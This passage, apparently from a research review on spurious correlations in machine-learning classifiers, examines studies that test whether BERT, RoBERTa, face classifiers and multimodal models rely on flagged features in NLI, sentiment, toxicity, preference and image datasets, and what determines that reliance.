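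The odds ratio was still a poor guide to the size of the effect. Across the ten rules, the drop in probability has a rank correlation of about −0.3 with the odds ratio and about 0.7 with how common the pattern is among its label's examples. The three word-overlap rules had the largest effects but ranked only fifth, eighth and ninth by odds ratio. Ten overlapping rules are not enough to show that this pattern holds in general.

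The counts of nine and six also exaggerate the difference between the models. Of the ten rules, three are versions of word overlap, six concern negative or absolute words, and one concerns length. RoBERTa relied on at least one rule of each kind. The counts are not an estimate of how often models use flagged features in general, because the ten rules were the highest-ranked of 172 candidates.

Some of the measured drops may come from edits that changed the meaning too much. A reviewer who checked 50 of the accepted inference edits found that five had weakened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points on those, the average would fall by 8 points even if the model didn't rely on the feature. Such edits cannot explain the drops for rules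 that only BERT relied on, because RoBERTa received the same edited sentences and hardly changed its predictions.

Word overlap is harder to interpret because removing shared words from an entailment means replacing them with synonyms or paraphrases, which can make the inference harder. Joshi and colleagues found that pairs with high overlap seem to require different knowledge from pairs with low overlap. A 15-point drop could therefore come from the model's reliance on overlap, its difficulty with the new wording, or both. Paraphrasing the same pairs while keeping the overlap high would help separate these explanations.

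### Sentiment and toxicity

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (mostly single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). The ten features from each were nearly all words of praise or criticism, such as "excellent" and "awful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five features in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them. The average change was 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 points for IMDB.

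BERT may still use words like "excellent" despite this result. An edit that keeps a review positive has to reword the praise, so "an excellent film" might become "a film that works from start to finish". Any model that understands both phrases should make the same prediction. The test therefore measures whether the model needs those particular words when the rest of the text has the same sentiment. IMDB reviews average about 231 words, so other praise may remain even if the edit only deletes one adjective.

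BERT probably had not learned to ignore these words. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB features from the model's activations, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The model apparently depended on something the words have in common, as one would hope of a sentiment classifier. The zeros are useful for an audit because they give no reason to remove the words from the data, but they come from one model and one random seed.

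For toxicity, by contrast, both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten features from CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. These features included words for religions, races and sexual orientations, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points, although the reviewer judged that the original label was still correct for 49 of 50 edited comments.

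Ravuru and Srivastava accept that those figures are upper bounds on the features' individual effects. When a comment contained several of the features, GPT-4o removed them together, and the analysis credited each one with the whole change. If a comment contained a religious word, an insult and several uses of "you", the drop credited to "you" could come mostly from removing the insult. In a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others, nine of the ten features, all except interjections, still passed on BERT.

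Ravuru and Srivastava excuse sentiment words because reviewers use them to express sentiment. By the same reasoning, an insult such as "idiot" is part of what makes a comment toxic. A model's reliance on a word for a religion is a much clearer fault, because such a word is not part of what makes a comment toxic.

They then used the features to correct the models by retraining only the last layer on groups balanced by feature and label. For BERT, accuracy in the group with the most errors rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with identity labels assigned by people. Accuracy reached only 64.8% when they replaced UNMASK's rules with the top ten single words by PMI. All ten words were insults, whereas UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's makers had recorded. With a different correction method, however, the PMI words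 did better, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's rules.

The editing test added little to the correction. Using all ten features, including the interjections that had failed the stricter test, gave 70.7%, a difference of about one point, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. Editing is most useful for deciding whether a model has a problem.

### Preference data without a model

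Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK's statistical stages on RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. They attribute the highest odds ratio, 161 in the safety examples, to apologetic refusals, but in their full results it belongs to a narrower rule that combines a prompt about personal information with a refusal phrase. Apologetic language alone had an odds ratio of 25.5. In the maths examples, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the examples that test whether an answer stays on the subject, responses of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones.

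These figures describe only the data, because no reward model was involved. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, and a good reward model should probably score it higher. The opening phrase in the maths answers is more likely to be a spurious feature, because it contributes nothing to solving the problem.

None of the 95 candidates passed on the examples that test precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava cannot tell whether those examples lack surface patterns or contain patterns their rules could not express. A rule written as a line of code can count words or headings, but it can't detect a writing style or a topic that has no fixed vocabulary.

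### Earlier tests of single words

In 2021, Gardner and colleagues tested models on single words, using the 50 words with the highest *z*-statistics for each label and the 50 with the lowest. They gave each word to a trained model twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability of the label. On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the probability of entailment by 14.7 points compared with the low-scoring ones, contradiction by 12.5 and neutral by 7.9. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, they raised the probability of entailment by 2.2 points.

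The experiment shows that a group of words that shifts a model's answer can include ordinary words such as "to" and "for", whose associations are too weak to stand out by PMI. It does not identify which of the 50 words matter. Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith tested models on whole sentences. For each label, they took the 50 or so words most strongly associated with it in the training data, such as "nobody", which appears in 2,381 SNLI training examples, 2,368 of them labeled contradiction. They then divided the test examples by whether one of these words appears with its usual label or a different one. A model that relies on the words should make more mistakes when the label is different. RoBERTa did so on SNLI and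 on a dataset of duplicate questions, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. The evidence was much weaker on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

They then tried to remove the associations by weighting the training examples so that thousands of words would be about equally common under every label. The average imbalance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 on the duplicate questions. Models retrained on the weighted data still made significantly more mistakes on the unusual examples of both datasets, although the evidence was weaker than before.

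One possible reason is that the weights made other associations worse. For a random sample of word pairs in SNLI, the average imbalance roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. A model could have learned the old single-word associations through those pairs. Weighting also adds no new examples. If only 13 examples with "nobody" have an unusual label, increasing their weight just makes the same 13 sentences count more in training.

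The persistence is less surprising given that the weighting removed less than a third of SNLI's average imbalance. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled, which would cause more mistakes even in a model that ignored the words. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that such examples can be of lower quality. Their results show how difficult it is to remove an association from text, but editing a word in a sentence and checking whether the model's prediction changes would give stronger evidence that the model relies on that word.

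### Face classifiers that depart from their data

A model can also fail to use an association that is in the data, or rely on a feature that has hardly any association with the label there. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) studied classifiers for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, such as "smiling" and "pointy nose".

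Their method changes a photograph until one classifier's score falls substantially, then gives the changed photograph to the other classifiers. To keep the picture realistic, it works on the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a list of numbers and reconstructs it. The measure is

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\text{change in the other classifier's score}}{\text{change in the first classifier's score}}$$

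A relative change near 1 means the two scores fall together, and one near 0 means the second hardly responds. In a check with a known answer, the researchers added 30% of the eyebrow classifier's score to the smile classifier's. For one example photograph, the relative change between smiles and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

A data audit would have flagged being male and having a big nose, which were strongly correlated in the training labels. They were also strongly correlated in the classifiers' predictions, but their relative change was low, so the classifiers had apparently not used the association. The audit would have missed pointy noses and smiles, which were barely correlated in the labels. Their relative change was high, which suggests that the classifiers did use that association.

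The second finding needs some caution. The 40 classifiers share every layer except the last, so features learned for one attribute are available to all the others. The autoencoder may also alter the mouth when it alters the nose, and the smile classifier could then be responding correctly to that change. Cohen and colleagues treat the link between nose and smile as one that the classifier introduced, but an edit restricted to the mouth would be a stronger test.

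### Recognising a dataset from the model

If models absorb the associations in their training data, it should be possible to identify the data from the model. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) tried this in *idSCD* with Pythia-14M, a language model with only 14 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on different mixtures of datasets in three areas: emotions, the native language of people writing in English, and sections of medical abstracts.

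For each keyword, they measured how closely the model's representation of the word matched each label's direction in the last layer. This is similar to Gardner and colleagues' single-word inputs, since both measure which label the model associates with a word on its own. The scores for thousands of keywords form a fingerprint of the model, which they compared with the fingerprint of a model trained on one dataset alone.

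A controlled test compared a model trained on the whole group of datasets with a model trained without one of them. Subtracting the second model's fingerprint from the first's always gave a difference that matched the missing dataset better than any other. In a more practical test, which used only the model under inspection and a reference model, the method identified the emotion datasets with an AUC of 0.980. It beat four existing methods on the emotion and medical data and scored slightly below the best of them on native languages.

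Part of this success may not come from the models. Gobeajă and colleagues extract a separate keyword list for each training mixture, apparently from its texts, and set a word's scores to zero if it is missing from the list. The pattern of zeros could then help identify a dataset regardless of what the model had learned. The medical datasets also came from splitting one collection by topic, which made their vocabularies easier to tell apart.

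Even with perfect fingerprints, the method does not separate spurious associations from relevant ones. A model trained on an emotion dataset learns that "furious" means anger, and it also learns any accidental patterns from how the data was collected. The result concerns what a model retains, which may differ from what it uses. The same limit applies to the agreement that Drenkow and colleagues found between detectability and probes.

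### What decides whether a model uses a feature

A feature is most useful to a model when no better one is available. Suppose that half the patients are ill and, as in hospital A, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a tag. A shadow on the lung also matches the diagnosis, with errors unrelated to the tag's. The table gives the probability of illness that an ideal classifier would calculate for a patient with a shadow:

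| Accuracy of the shadow | With the tag | Without the tag | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.1% | 50.0% | 44.1 |
| 95% | 98.7% | 82.6% | 16.1 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 3.6 |

The tag's odds ratio is 16 in every row, but its influence almost disappears as the shadow becomes more reliable. In the middle row, removing the tag changes the probability by 16 percentage points but leaves the answer as "ill", so a test that counted only changed answers would miss this effect.

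Networks learn some features more easily than others, so a feature's influence on a trained model doesn't depend only on how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls ease of learning *availability* and how well a feature indicates the label *predictivity*. The experiments used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the bird itself was a nearly perfect guide to the label. As the background became more predictive, the networks made more mistakes on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels. An ideal classifier would have been far less sensitive to the change. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on those pictures.

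*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability on realistic datasets. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix that describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In the simplest case, where the kernel stays fixed and training minimises squared error, each pattern in the labels has its own rate of learning:

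$$\text{remaining error}=\text{initial error}\times e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *t* is training time and *λ* is the pattern's eigenvalue, which is large if the kernel makes that pattern easy to fit. By the time the error for a pattern with *λ* = 1 has fallen to 1%, the error for one with *λ* = 0.1 is still 63%. The network can therefore fit most of the labels using a tag that matches an easy pattern before it has learned much about the shadow. The paper measures a feature's availability by how well it aligns with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. Unlike an odds ratio, this measure depends on the network as well as the data.

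Pretraining changes which features are easy to learn. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT but much more pretraining. Ravuru and Srivastava found that it scored 74.5% on HANS, the test built to expose reliance on word overlap, while BERT scored 52.4%. On the toxicity data, RoBERTa's accuracy in the worst group was slightly lower than BERT's. More pretraining seems to have helped the model with grammar without weakening its association between identity words and toxicity.

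Serrano and colleagues found a similar contrast on QNLI. They found little evidence that the pretrained RoBERTa models relied on the flagged words, but very strong evidence that a network trained from scratch on the same data did (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶¹). That network also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference.

Architecture and training method may matter less when models learn from the same data. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Wang, Moayeri and colleagues sorted the pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by how strongly they showed spurious cues such as water around an otter. They compared 89 models' accuracy on pictures with strong and weak cues. Classes with large gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in the others, and Wang, Moayeri and colleagues concluded that training data influences these biases far more than training method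 does. The models may agree partly because otters out of water are harder to recognise. Still, the result fits the MNLI table, where BERT and RoBERTa differed on particular rules but shared all three kinds of bias.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. It used GPT-4 to suggest objects that often appear alongside a target, such as a feeder beside a bird, and an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly they showed each object. The five models then answered whether the target was present.

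| Model, on the COCO photographs | Target recognised, with cue | Target recognised, without cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers report the cue with the biggest gap for each target. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and a model that recognised 90% of targets regardless of the cue, the biggest gap among 20 unrelated cues would typically be about 8 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps exceed a random baseline, so chance does not fully explain them.

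Ravuru and Srivastava object that SpurLens compares different photographs and so measures a correlation. For example, a fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or more oddly lit than one in a street. In a further experiment that comes closer to an edit, the researchers deleted the parts of each picture that contained the target before the model processed it. Llama still reported the target in 34.8% of the COCO pictures with strong cues and in 15.1% of those with weak cues. The shape of the missing area may have revealed some targets, but it should have done so in both groups.

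Prompt instructions did not solve the problem. Even when the prompt named the strongest cue, the three models tested still had recognition gaps of 7 to 10 points. Simple classifiers trained on features from the image encoder also showed gaps, so the bias does not come only from the language model.

Most of the training data behind the five models is unpublished, so SpurLens cannot show whether an audit of it would have predicted these cues. Jiang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, since they traced the "hope" habit from Tulu 3's public training data to the chatbot.
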